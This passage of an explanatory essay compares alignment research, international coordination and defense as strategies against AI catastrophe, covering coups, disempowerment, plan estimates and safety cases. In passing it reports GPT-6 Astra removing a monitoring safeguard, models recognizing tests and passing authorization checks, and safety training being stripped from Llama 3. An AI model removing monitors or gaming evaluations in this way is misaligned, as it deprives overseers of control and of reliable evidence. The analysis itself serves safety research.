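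MacAskill and Moorhouse explain why people can't leave this problem to a later superintelligence. An AI system acting alone has to acquire power from nothing, while a president or general already has some. A coup could therefore succeed with less capable AI than an AI takeover would require, so it could happen earlier. A superintelligence built after the coup would belong to the people who had seized power.

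They also think power-sharing agreements are easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of controlling everything, but a government that has already won has no reason to share.

No one has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument is based on how past coups worked and on predictions about AI. Secret loyalties and exclusive access could become serious problems sooner than robot soldiers, because replacing a company's engineers takes only software, while replacing an army would take large numbers of drones and robots or a military that was already automated.

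### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a catastrophe that could happen without a terrorist or a plotter. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also have influence simply because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to labor, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of the economy.

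If AI does most of the work, this dependence disappears. A strike achieves little when the employer can operate without human workers, and a government that taxes AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil, which tend to be less accountable to their people because they depend on them less. Norway is one exception. It remained a democracy after it found oil, but it already had strong institutions and still needed Norwegians to work.

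People could gradually lose influence over companies and government even if every AI system were perfectly aligned with its owner. A company might let AI make its decisions because its rivals do, and a ministry might automate its offices because this is cheaper and faster. In the milder version of this future, people stay rich but no longer direct the economy. In the worse one, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them.

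Attempts to solve the problem in one place can move it elsewhere. If the government supports everyone who has lost a job, people keep their incomes, but the government gains economic power over them. Plan A of *AI 2040*, in which most people would live on a public dividend, would create the kind of dependence that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Gradual disempowerment is therefore an argument for slowing deployment, which is different from slowing development of the best models. Governments could require that humans make certain decisions, limit the property AI systems can own, or tax AI revenue and use the money to keep people in important jobs. These measures slow economic growth. If one country grows by 3 percent a year and an equally large rival grows by 10 percent, the first economy will be about a quarter the size of the second after 20 years. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that such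 limits need international coordination and will probably only delay disempowerment. They say nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. The assumption is open to doubt because AI companies need investors, electricity and customers, and voters who lose their jobs may demand limits on AI long before they lose their influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would weaken such a reaction. Much depends on whether people react while institutions still need them, which is more likely if AI spreads over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*.

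Aligned AI could help here too. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that would represent individual people's interests and keep up with the AI systems replacing people. But people would need to have these delegates, and institutions would need to listen to them, while people still had enough influence to insist on both.

### What else cannot wait

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an intelligence explosion to bring many challenges besides alignment, because a century of technological progress could happen in a decade. They calculate that one deadly insect-sized drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. If AI systems turn out to have feelings, people will have to decide what rights to give them, a question societies have barely considered. A rule of "one AI instance, one vote" would give the most power to whichever systems copied themselves fastest.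 The first country to exploit resources in space could turn a short technological lead into permanent dominance. AI could also make propaganda far more persuasive, or help a regime preserve its values indefinitely.

They would leave some of this work for later, because nanotechnology and technologies that change people's preferences will probably arrive late enough for advanced AI to help. Space law is more urgent, because they expect countries to make major new agreements by about 2027, and the last important one has lasted nearly 60 years. Elections and appointments also take time, so the officials in charge during an intelligence explosion may take office years before it starts. Using even good AI advice takes preparation, because procurement and privacy rules could prevent officials from using it when they need it most.

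MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that solving alignment would leave urgent work undone. They don't claim that the remaining work is harder than alignment, and the length of this list doesn't show that it is. They discuss AI takeover first, call the risk substantial, and say it still gets too little attention.

### If alignment remains unsolved

People who put alignment first can reply that this argument assumes success at alignment, which nobody has achieved. The Hugging Face break-in and GPT-6 Astra's removal of a monitoring safeguard are direct evidence of AI systems exceeding their authority, while AI-enabled coups and pandemics remain predictions. But the incidents of 2026 did far less damage than a coup or pandemic would, and better management could have prevented some of them, such as the one in September that began with a configuration error.

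Misalignment could also turn an attempted coup into an AI takeover, because someone who replaces soldiers with AI removes the people who could have stopped the AI from taking power for itself. A terrorist or dictator can use only a system that follows instructions, so misuse and coups are most likely to be the larger danger while AI is capable but still controllable. Misalignment becomes more important as systems approach superintelligence.

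Which problem deserves more effort also depends on how solving one affects the other. Suppose misalignment has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and misuse and bad governance together have an independent 20 percent chance. The total risk is then 44 percent. Solving alignment would lower it to 20 percent, while solving the other problems would lower it only to 30 percent. But if obedient AI made coups and misuse easier, and so raised the risk from misuse and bad governance to 35 percent, solving alignment would reduce the total by only nine percentage points. Solving misuse and governance would reduce it by 14, even though misalignment was initially the larger danger.

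## How alignment difficulty and timelines change the order

Different percentages in that example could easily reverse the answer. The percentages that seem right depend mostly on beliefs about how hard alignment is and how soon very powerful AI will arrive. In 2024, Martin and co-authors mapped how these beliefs should affect the choice of strategy.

### A map of three strategies

They compare three strategies:

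- Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI companies and help them build protective technologies early. Careful developers stay ahead of careless ones, and aligned systems spread through society before dangerous ones do. Buterin's defensive acceleration is one version.
- Under strategic advantage, the United States or a group of allies takes control of its AI companies, builds an aligned system first and uses it to contain everyone else's. Aschenbrenner's plan to win the race belongs here.
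- Under a global moratorium, countries jointly stop or sharply slow development above some level of capability. MIRI's draft treaty is an example, and Plan A of *AI 2040* also fits best here.

One axis of the map is alignment difficulty. At the easy end, current training methods keep working all the way to superintelligence. At the other end, any system built with today's basic approach will seek power once it is far more capable than people, whatever precautions its developers take. The other axis is the time until AI can fully replace someone who works remotely, from about three years to more than thirty. Simplified, the recommendations are:

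| Alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger oversight, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

Long timelines favor cooperative development because regulators, researchers and defenders all have time to learn. Decades of work might solve alignment even if it is very hard. If alignment is easy but time is short, the main danger is that powerful AI reaches criminals and hostile states before society has adapted, and one dominant project could prevent this. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins the race, because nobody can control the result. Martin and co-authors also lean toward a moratorium when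 timelines are extremely short, even if alignment is fairly easy, because rushed developers may fail to solve a solvable problem.

A moratorium puts coordination first, while strategic advantage starts with alignment because a country needs AI that obeys it to dominate others. Strategic advantage also postpones coordination until the winner can set the terms. Cooperative development comes closest to the defense route, but it also needs enough regulation to keep careful developers ahead and enough aligned AI to do much of the defending, so it has no clear bottleneck.

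Martin and co-authors assume in their map that people start out roughly indifferent between the strategies, which they admit is unrealistic. Someone who expects a national AI project to cause a war should still oppose the project in most cases, though less strongly if alignment is easy and time is short. The map also treats every strategy as feasible. Martin and co-authors think advocates would have the easiest time getting cooperative development adopted and the hardest time with a moratorium, but they leave this out of the recommendations. This matters most if timelines are short, because a moratorium could then be the best policy for governments to adopt but a poor use of the two years advocates have left.

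People who don't know how hard alignment is or how soon advanced AI will arrive have a reason to start with cooperative development, because it is the easiest approach to change later. Governments can tighten regulation into a moratorium or turn a partnership with companies into a national project, while an arms race is much harder to call off. But starting with cooperative development helps only if governments notice in time that they need to switch.

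### Whether attackers or defenders have the advantage

The offense-defense balance is a third variable that tends to move with the other two. Harder alignment helps attackers, because defenders have fewer AI systems they can trust and face more misaligned ones. Short timelines also help attackers, because organizations are slow to adopt defenses.

If attackers have a large advantage over defenders, cooperative development is less attractive, because it accepts that dangerous capabilities will eventually spread. Martin and co-authors then favor strategic advantage, which would keep those capabilities inside one guarded project. That works only if nobody steals the project's models. For anyone who expects theft, as Barnett and Scher do, the attackers' advantage is a better argument for a moratorium than for strategic advantage.

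The balance between attack and defense differs between fields, so it is consistent to put defense first for hospital computers and still want strict limits on models that design biological viruses.

The speed of takeoff relative to how quickly AI spreads also matters. If AI improves faster than rivals can copy it, the leading project may get far ahead, which gives everyone a reason to race. If rivals can always catch up, no country gains a decisive advantage, and ordinary deterrence might keep the peace without an ambitious treaty.

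### Anthropic's three scenarios

In 2023 Anthropic described three scenarios that differ only in how difficult alignment is. In the optimistic scenario, existing methods are largely sufficient, and the main dangers are misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, people can't control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so nobody should build one.

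Each scenario suggests a different order. In the optimistic scenario, defense and limits on the abuse of power come first, because alignment needs little further help. In the intermediate scenario, alignment comes first, because that is where research makes the most difference. In the pessimistic scenario, coordination comes first. Anthropic wrote that its job would then be to gather evidence that safety methods can't prevent disaster and to urge the world's institutions to stop dangerous development.

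Anthropic's scheme leaves out timelines, so it conflicts with the map in one case. If alignment is easy and powerful AI is three years away, Martin and co-authors recommend a dominant national project, because they doubt that society could build its defenses in time.

Either scheme is useful only to someone who can tell how hard alignment is, and Anthropic warned that a pessimistic world might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect record in OpenAI's authorization test, as people would expect if alignment were fairly easy, but a model that recognized the test could do the same. If such a record had a 90 percent chance of appearing when alignment is easy and a 60 percent chance when it is hard, someone who started at even odds should raise their estimate of the chance that alignment is easy only to 60 percent.

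### How much time politics allows

In full, Greenblatt's ranking of plans by political will looks like this:

| Greenblatt's plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Almost none |
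| E | Almost nobody | None |

His estimate of the risk of an AI takeover rises from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. His plan letters only partly match those in *AI 2040*, where Plan B is specifically a campaign of sabotage against China.

Alignment difficulty can also be measured in time and compared with the time that politics allows. If researchers with AI help need four more months, a company's own lead may be enough, and alignment can come first. If they need two years, a government has to act before they can finish. If they need eight years, they depend on an international agreement. If they need thirty, even Plan A is too short, and only a lasting halt would give them enough time. Kokotajlo guesses that alignment will take more than a year, which would rule out Plans C, D and E.

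Companies may not allow even the months that Plan C requires. According to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, roughly 40 percent of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it fully automated its AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answer was that it would be three months ahead and would give up one month, which is half the minimum in Greenblatt's Plan C. A show of hands at a talk is weak evidence, but many of these people would know how their employers make such decisions.

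The order changes again under Plan E. Greenblatt thinks people in that situation should focus on building political will, because a finished alignment method is useless if nobody in charge cares enough to apply it.

### The *AI 2040* estimates

Eli Lifland put numbers on a similar set of plans in "Comparing Possible Plans", a supplement to *AI 2040*. Hamamoto gives these figures from it, as of October 2026:

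| Plan in *AI 2040* | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company spends its lead | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The middle columns give Lifland's medians for each plan, assuming someone attempts it from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five of the authors, who all consider Plan D the most likely.

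These estimates are personal judgments about events with no precedent. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. His co-authors disagree widely about the race, with Kokotajlo giving it a 10 percent chance of avoiding a takeover and Greenblatt giving it 55 percent. The estimates for Plan A range only from 70 to 81 percent.

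Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. The range for Plan A is lower than the 5 to 20 percent that 80,000 Hours reported in July, perhaps because that estimate also covered similar agreements. Kokotajlo's 15 percent estimate of total catastrophe under Plan A is below the 19 to 30 percent chance of a takeover that the supplement implies. He must either think some takeovers would fall short of total catastrophe or have used different assumptions.

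Plan A does better in these estimates largely because it allows far more safety work. Lifland expects about 200 researcher-years of it under Plan D and a million under Plan A. The computing power for safety would equal 500,000 H100s running for a year under Plan D and 100 billion under Plan A.

### Research or coordination

Lifland's figures allow a rough comparison of alignment research with work toward an agreement. Suppose Plan D has a 37.5 percent chance of happening, the middle of the estimated range. Research that raises Plan D's chance of avoiding a takeover from 25 to 30 percent then adds 0.375 × 5, or about 1.9 percentage points, to the overall chance. Plan A's chance of avoiding a takeover is 72 percent, so coordination work that shifts one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.01 × (72 − 25), or 0.47 points. Coordination work therefore has to shift about four points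 to do as much good as the research.

Moving four points would be a large achievement, because it would nearly double Plan A's chance if that chance starts at 5 percent. But improving Plan D by five points would be difficult too. If the whole difference between Plans A and D came from the number of researcher-years, and every doubling helped equally, each doubling would add about 3.8 points. A five-point gain would then require about 500 researcher-years under Plan D instead of 200. Even that is probably too optimistic, because Plan A also gives researchers more computing power and about five more years.

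The next table shows the effect of changing one belief at a time. In every row but one, the research adds five points to the chance of success only under Plan D.

| Belief | Gain from research, in points | Gain per point moved from D to A | Points coordination must move to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.9 | 0.47 | 4.0 |
| Plan D has a 25% chance of happening | 1.3 | 0.47 | 2.7 |
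| Plan D has a 50% chance of happening | 2.5 | 0.47 | 5.3 |
| Plan D avoids takeover 10% of the time | 1.9 | 0.62 | 3.0 |
| Plan D avoids takeover 55% of the time | 1.9 | 0.17 | 11.0 |
| Plan A avoids takeover only 50% of the time | 1.9 | 0.25 | 7.5 |
| Research adds five points whatever happens | 5.0 | 0.47 | 10.6 |

Suppose the same money could pay either for this research or for coordination work that moves five points. On the original figures, coordination is slightly better, gaining 2.35 points against 1.9. If the race has a 50 percent chance of happening, research is slightly better, with 2.5 points. If Greenblatt is right about the race, research is much better, because an agreement would then remove much less danger.

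The row in which Plan A succeeds only half the time may be the most realistic for coordination. Governments that agree only because of extra advocacy are likely to be reluctant, and they might carry out the plan worse than governments that would have agreed anyway.

The last row favors research because better alignment methods can be useful with or without an agreement. But five points under every plan is too generous, because a few hundred researcher-years of work now would add little to the million that Plan A would provide.

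Alignment difficulty also affects how much the research can achieve. If alignment is very easy, developers will probably succeed without extra help, and if it is very hard, a year of research during a race will barely change the outcome. Research is most likely to gain five points when the difficulty is between these extremes, much as in Anthropic's intermediate scenario.

The comparison so far counts only misaligned takeovers. Under Plan D, Lifland gives a 25 percent chance of avoiding a takeover and a 10 percent chance of a great future, so 40 percent of the cases without a takeover lead to a great future. If that share stays the same, the five-point gain from research raises the overall chance of a great future by 0.75 points. Moving one point of probability from Plan D to Plan A raises it by 0.32 points, so coordination has to move only about 2.3 points to match the research.

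Defense also does better on this measure. Lifland's table has no defense-first plan, but if better defenses and stronger checks on coups raised the 40 percent share to 50 percent, that would add about 0.9 points, slightly more than the research does. Someone who cares about everything that could go wrong therefore has more reason to invest in coordination and defense than someone who counts only takeovers.

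Alignment difficulty also affects which kind of agreement to seek. Lifland prefers the slowdown in Plan A over a halt, mainly because he sees a 35 to 40 percent risk that an agreement will dissolve or badly weaken within five years, and a slowdown would have produced more alignment research than a halt by then. If agreements were very durable, he would consider the two plans close in value and might prefer the halt. The slowdown also loses its advantage if alignment is too hard for expert-level AI to help much.

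### What current forecasts suggest

On September 30, 2026, Kokotajlo repeated to a US Senate subcommittee his estimate that AI research has a 50% chance of being fully automated by the end of 2028. *AI 2040* instead uses 2030, which was roughly Larsen's median when the team started the project. When the team finished *AI 2027* in 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all intellectual work) was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

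Hamamoto reports that the team shortened its forecasts slightly in August 2026 and judged that AI was advancing 70 to 90 percent as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. At that pace, an event the scenario placed in October 2027, 30 months after publication, would happen between January and November 2028.

These forecasters work together, so their dates are not independent evidence. METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete alone are one of the trends Kokotajlo finds most convincing, but they have become hard to interpret because the newest models exceed what the test can measure. Narayanan and Kapoor's much slower forecast is about how fast organizations adopt AI, so it could be right even if AI companies automate their own research by 2028.

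If Kokotajlo's date is right, about two years remain, nearly all of that time under a president who opposes limits on AI capability. Lifland's estimates assume plans that don't begin until 2029, so there is an even chance that AI research will be fully automated before any of those plans starts. In that case, the practical order is alignment first, using whatever lead the companies have, along with rules that one government can impose quickly. Kokotajlo asked the senators to have leading companies cut the share of their computing power they use for AI research from about half to about 10 percent.

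That order works only if alignment takes months. If it takes years, the best remaining chance is an agreement that governments currently reject. Short timelines make coordination more necessary but less likely, so two people who both expect full automation in 2028 can still disagree about what to work on.

Coordination has the most favorable conditions if advanced AI arrives between 2031 and 2035. A new president would have two to six years to act, and engineers could have the monitoring equipment ready by then if they started soon. Work done today on treaty text and chip tracking would have time to produce results.

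If powerful AI is decades away, the case for defense is stronger. Hospitals could replace their old software, building owners could install air filters, and alignment researchers could study many generations of models before the dangerous ones arrived. A halt beginning now would give up the benefits of AI for a long time to prevent a distant danger. But if governments waited too long, an agreement might be harder to enforce, because training a dangerous system would by then take far fewer chips.

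Someone who finds all these dates plausible has a reason to prepare for the earliest first, since people can still prepare for 2045 after 2030 has passed. This argument is weaker for slow projects. A government that wants trained inspectors or secure power grids in 2033 may have to start paying for them now, even if it thinks 2028 is the more likely date.

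## What each route needs from the others

Each route would be easier to follow if people had already made progress on the other two. A route has a hard dependency on something if it can't succeed without it, and a soft dependency if having it only makes success more likely. A bottleneck has to be a hard dependency of both other routes.

| Route | What it needs | Hard or soft |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Time, from coordination | Soft if the research takes months, hard if it takes years |
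| Alignment | Secure models, from defense | Hard for a developer that relies on its lead |
| Coordination | Evidence of danger and safety, from alignment | Soft for starting an agreement, hard for safely lifting its limits |
| Coordination | Protection against cheaters, from defense | Soft, because inspections do some of the same work |
| Defense | Trustworthy AI, from alignment | Soft for air filters, hard against a superintelligence |
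| Defense | Slower growth of threats, from coordination | Hard where threats outrun any possible response |

### Time and security for alignment research

OpenAI's September pause shows why alignment researchers may need an agreement. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, says that the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company's leaders make such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen security and alignment, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

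Suppose every company would wait six weeks on its own, but six months if its rivals did the same. Alignment problems that take between six weeks and six months to solve could then be solved in time only with an agreement.

Defense is needed because models can be stolen. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who copies them has the model. Theft can end a company's lead, and the thief can also undo the company's alignment work. A 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov, which Barnett and Scher cite, describes removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes. That training mostly taught the model to refuse harmful requests, so deeper kinds of alignment may be harder to remove.

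A company with poor security can still align its own model, but it can't rely on a lead to give it time to do so.

### Safety cases as evidence for an agreement

Governments can agree to limit AI just because they are afraid of it, but they need better evidence to lift the limits safely. Barnett and Scher would end the halt they propose only when people had "justified confidence" that further development would not cause a catastrophe. They also think it is currently impossible to ban misaligned AI while letting capability advance, because no method reliably distinguishes misaligned systems from aligned ones. Until researchers find one, an agreement has to limit something that inspectors can measure, such as computing power.

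A safety case is one way to present the missing evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it is too weak to do serious harm. If it isn't, developers can argue that their safeguards would stop it even if it tried. Once a model can defeat the safeguards, developers have to show that it wouldn't try, which is the part that depends on alignment science.

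OpenAI moved toward this approach on September 29, when it published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The guidelines recommend tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, limits on how often a model may recognize that it is being tested, and monitoring that can automatically pause a training run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as calling safety cases "an aspirational north star". OpenAI admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behavior.

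By November 18, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had applied a similar rule in August, when it held back its largest planned training run partly to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (quoted in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*).

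In all these examples, OpenAI judges its own models. A safety case helps companies coordinate when rivals have to pass the same test. The November 30 proposal would require this at a series of capability thresholds. Before crossing one, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first test would be whether people can reliably monitor the model. A careful company would then fall less far behind by waiting for evidence, because its competitors would have to wait too.

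The thresholds need a common measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, so lower is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

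The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the thresholds. OpenAI's separate September proposal for international standards calls for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*. But NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI* notes that those standards would not automatically require licenses or reviews before release. They would help governments compare evidence, but they wouldn't oblige anyone to stop when the evidence is bad.

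### Drexler's defensive stability

A government may accept the evidence that AI is dangerous and still fear that its rival will cheat on an agreement. Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about AI strategy, argues in *Coercive Cooperation* that advanced AI could remove much of this fear by making defense so strong that cheating would be pointless.

He starts from the idea that very capable AI would let countries design and build complicated systems quickly and in enormous numbers. Rival powers could use this ability to deploy more defenses than existing weapons could overcome. They could also build inspection systems that show whether a rival's forces are defensive without exposing its legitimate secrets. Since neither side could conquer the other, each would have more to gain from sharing the wealth that AI creates.

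Drexler builds on a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that rivalry is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI would help with both problems. Drexler's related essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* argues that defense wouldn't have to be cheaper than attack, because countries could build far more of it while inspectors prevented a matching buildup of offensive weapons.

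In Drexler's illustration, each country gets a payoff of 95 if both cooperate. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other gets −100. If both seek domination, neither can know in advance where between −100 and 100 it will end up. He thinks well-informed governments that trusted each other would cooperate.

But with these numbers, a government that is sure its rival will cooperate still does slightly better by cheating. If a race is worth 0 to each side, the middle of Drexler's range, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and defenses can solve it only by changing the payoffs. If they only reduce the victim's loss from 100 to 10, cheating on a cooperative rival is still worth 100 and remains the better choice. If they also reduce the cheater's gain to 60, a government should cooperate whenever it thinks its rival is more than 22 percent likely to do the same. Defenses therefore have to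 reduce the cheater's gain as well as the victim's loss.

Drexler assumes that people can steer superintelligent AI, so his plan works only if much of the alignment problem is solved first. He also expects governments to keep competing for now and change course only when the risks become too great. One objection is that the first country with such AI might use it to dominate others before the defenses exist. Drexler replies that nobody can be confident of winning until late in the race, if at all, and that a country which did become confident might provoke an attack.

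Barnett and Scher doubt that defense can keep up in every field, and their main example is biological weapons. Drexler suggests stopping such weapons earlier, by having AI monitor gene synthesis everywhere. He acknowledges that a system this powerful could itself be dystopian. It would also need the cooperation of every country where someone could make the genes, so the defense-first route would require a demanding agreement before defense could make agreements safe.

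### What defenders need

Air filters and stockpiled masks work without AI. But repairing software as fast as AI can find its flaws may require giving an AI repair system access to hospital networks or power grids. If that system misbehaved, it could cause the failure it was supposed to prevent. OpenAI wrote in November that it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. It gives models wider access later, with other controls in place.

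Defenders can make do with AI they only partly trust. They can let it propose a repair, then test the repair on a copy of the hospital's system before installing it. They can also have different AI systems check one another, as Drexler suggests for strategic advice, although systems with similar training may miss the same mistake. These precautions take time, and they would be much less useful against an attacker far more capable than the people doing the checking.

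Defenders also need new threats to appear slowly enough to counter. A single delay gives them a head start, but they can still fall behind if threats keep appearing faster than they can respond. If attackers gain a new method every six months and defenders need nine months to counter each one, defenders will counter only about two of every three, and the number of unanswered threats will keep growing unless defenders work on several at once. If an agreement slows AI development so that a new method appears only every ten months, the same defenders can keep up.

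The dependency is soft if defenders can solve this problem by hiring more people, and hard if no defense exists or no amount of money can speed one up. Barnett and Scher point out that the threat of retaliation doesn't deter a suicidal terrorist, so society needs a defense against each weapon such a person could obtain.

### Entering the circle by small steps

The three routes depend on each other in a circle. Researchers need time that an agreement could give them, governments want evidence and protection before they sign, and defenders need AI that researchers haven't yet learned to make trustworthy. Nobody could start if every need had to be met in full first, but where partial help is enough, a little progress on one problem makes the next step on another easier.

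Limited inspections can build the confidence needed for wider ones. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China will keep an agreement, and wants to be 70 percent confident before opening its most sensitive data centers. It could start with mutual visits to one ordinary data center. If a compliant government passes such an inspection 95 percent of the time and a cheating one passes 60 percent, one pass raises American confidence to 61 percent and a second raises it to 71 percent. The United States can then allow wider inspections, having risked little if its initial estimate was wrong.

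This works only if governments that plan to cheat are more likely to fail the early steps. A patient government could follow every rule during the small inspections and cheat once the agreement covered something important. The early steps are therefore more informative if they are hard to fake. Barnett and Scher suggest that if the American lead is long enough, the United States could halt its own development first and negotiate while the lead lasts. Halting would be a real sacrifice, so it would show China that the United States takes the danger seriously.

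The Treaty on Open Skies is a precedent for limited inspections. It let countries fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory to gain confidence about military activities. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia left in 2021, so countries can also reverse steps like this one.

### Counting the conditions for four scenarios

Barnett and Scher's four scenarios show how many of these needs a complete plan has to meet:

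- A global halt needs enough countries to agree and keep agreeing, and a way to detect and stop dangerous projects. Enforcement in turn requires that dangerous AI keeps needing many chips, or that governments find something else to control. Models and research secrets have to stay secure, and the authorities must not abuse their powers. Ending the halt safely requires alignment.
- An American national project has seven ways to fail. The United States has to stay ahead, keep its AI from terrorists, avoid war, have good enough chips and methods to reach superintelligence, and align it in a hurry. The system then has to provide a decisive advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons, and the government must be able to use that advantage without becoming a dictatorship.
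- The light-touch scenario, in which companies remain in charge, needs alignment to be fairly easy and defenses to hold in every important field. Barnett and Scher also doubt that governments would stay out once AI became militarily important.
- A standoff based on threats of sabotage needs rivals who can detect and stop each other's projects in time. Security has to be strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to get in. Even a stable standoff might not prevent companies from building a misaligned system for profit.

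The halt has two conditions, agreement and enforcement, while the national project has seven. This difference doesn't show that the halt is the best plan, because the count depends on how finely someone divides the conditions. Enforcement alone contains several, and the light-touch scenario also has only two main ones.

How likely each condition is to be met matters more than how many conditions there are. Seven independent conditions with an 80 percent chance each are all met about 21 percent of the time, while two with chances of 30 and 60 percent are both met only 18 percent of the time. Barnett and Scher themselves consider agreement among decision makers the hardest part of building an off switch, and they list "not a complete strategy" among the halt's drawbacks.

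The case for a halt is stronger on what happens when a condition fails. If alignment turns out to be much harder than expected, the national project could end in extinction, while a halt would only have to last longer. That advantage disappears if the halt collapses before researchers solve alignment.

The off switch could also succeed in more ways than the halt. Tracking chips and protecting model weights would be useful in several of the scenarios. A national project that discovered it was in danger could stop more easily if it had already brought American development under one authority. Barnett and Scher consider a minimal off switch that works only within the United States. It wouldn't stop a foreign project, but the United States could build it without any other country's consent.

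## How one route can undermine another

Success on one route can set back another. A better alignment method can speed up a race, and a pause that prevents one dangerous system can make the next one arrive more suddenly. The evidence for these harms ranges from real events to untested mathematical models.

### Alignment methods that improve the product

Training with human feedback is the standard example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worked on AI safety, trained AI systems by asking people which of two behaviors they preferred. OpenAI later used the method to build InstructGPT and then ChatGPT. ChatGPT's success attracted investment and competitors. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* says alignment training has been "instrumental" in the commercial deployment of language models.

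Suppose alignment will take five years and powerful AI is six years away, which leaves a year to spare. A new method shortens alignment research by a year, but it also makes AI so profitable that powerful systems arrive two years sooner. Researchers then need four years and have only four, which leaves no time to spare.

Nobody knows how large the effect was. OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, and companies that wanted a useful chatbot would probably have found a similar method. If that would have taken them another year, alignment researchers brought the product forward by only a year. The researchers also gained more capable systems to study.

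Funders can reduce this harm by favoring problems that companies have little commercial reason to solve, such as detecting hidden goals. But companies also have less reason to adopt the solutions, so this approach depends more on regulation.

### False reassurance

A safety test can do harm if it leads people to release a system they would otherwise have held back. Suppose officials block any model they think has more than a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. They put one model's risk at 20 percent, but it passes a test, so they lower their estimate to 5 percent and allow its release. If the test was weaker than they believed and the risk is actually 15 percent, the test has raised the danger from zero to 15 percent.

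*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on technology races between states, predicts something similar with autonomous weapons. At the time, major military powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of horrific mistakes. Partial progress on safety might convince governments that the weapons were safe enough while substantial risks remained. AI developers could make the same mistake, especially with models like GPT-6.2 Astra that often recognize when they are being tested.

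Auditors can help by publishing how often their tests miss deliberately misaligned models. Developers can also decide, before they see the scores, what result would justify a release.

### Cheaper safety and faster development

If researchers found a cheap way to align many AI systems and shared it with every company, the systems on the market could still be as risky a few years later as they were before. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains how, using Robert Trager and co-authors' model of the tradeoff between safety and performance.

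A safety discovery lets a company build the same system with less risk, or a more capable system with as much risk as before. Competition pushes the company toward the more capable system. This is called risk compensation, and it also happens when people drive faster because they are wearing seat belts.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how competition can cancel the whole benefit. Two companies can each finish sooner by skipping months of testing. Each company's chance of winning is its share of all the months skipped, so a company that skips ten months while its rival skips five wins two-thirds of the time. Every month the winner skipped adds two percentage points to the risk that its AI causes a disaster. Each company values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. Each company then skips ten months, and the risk of disaster is 20 percent.

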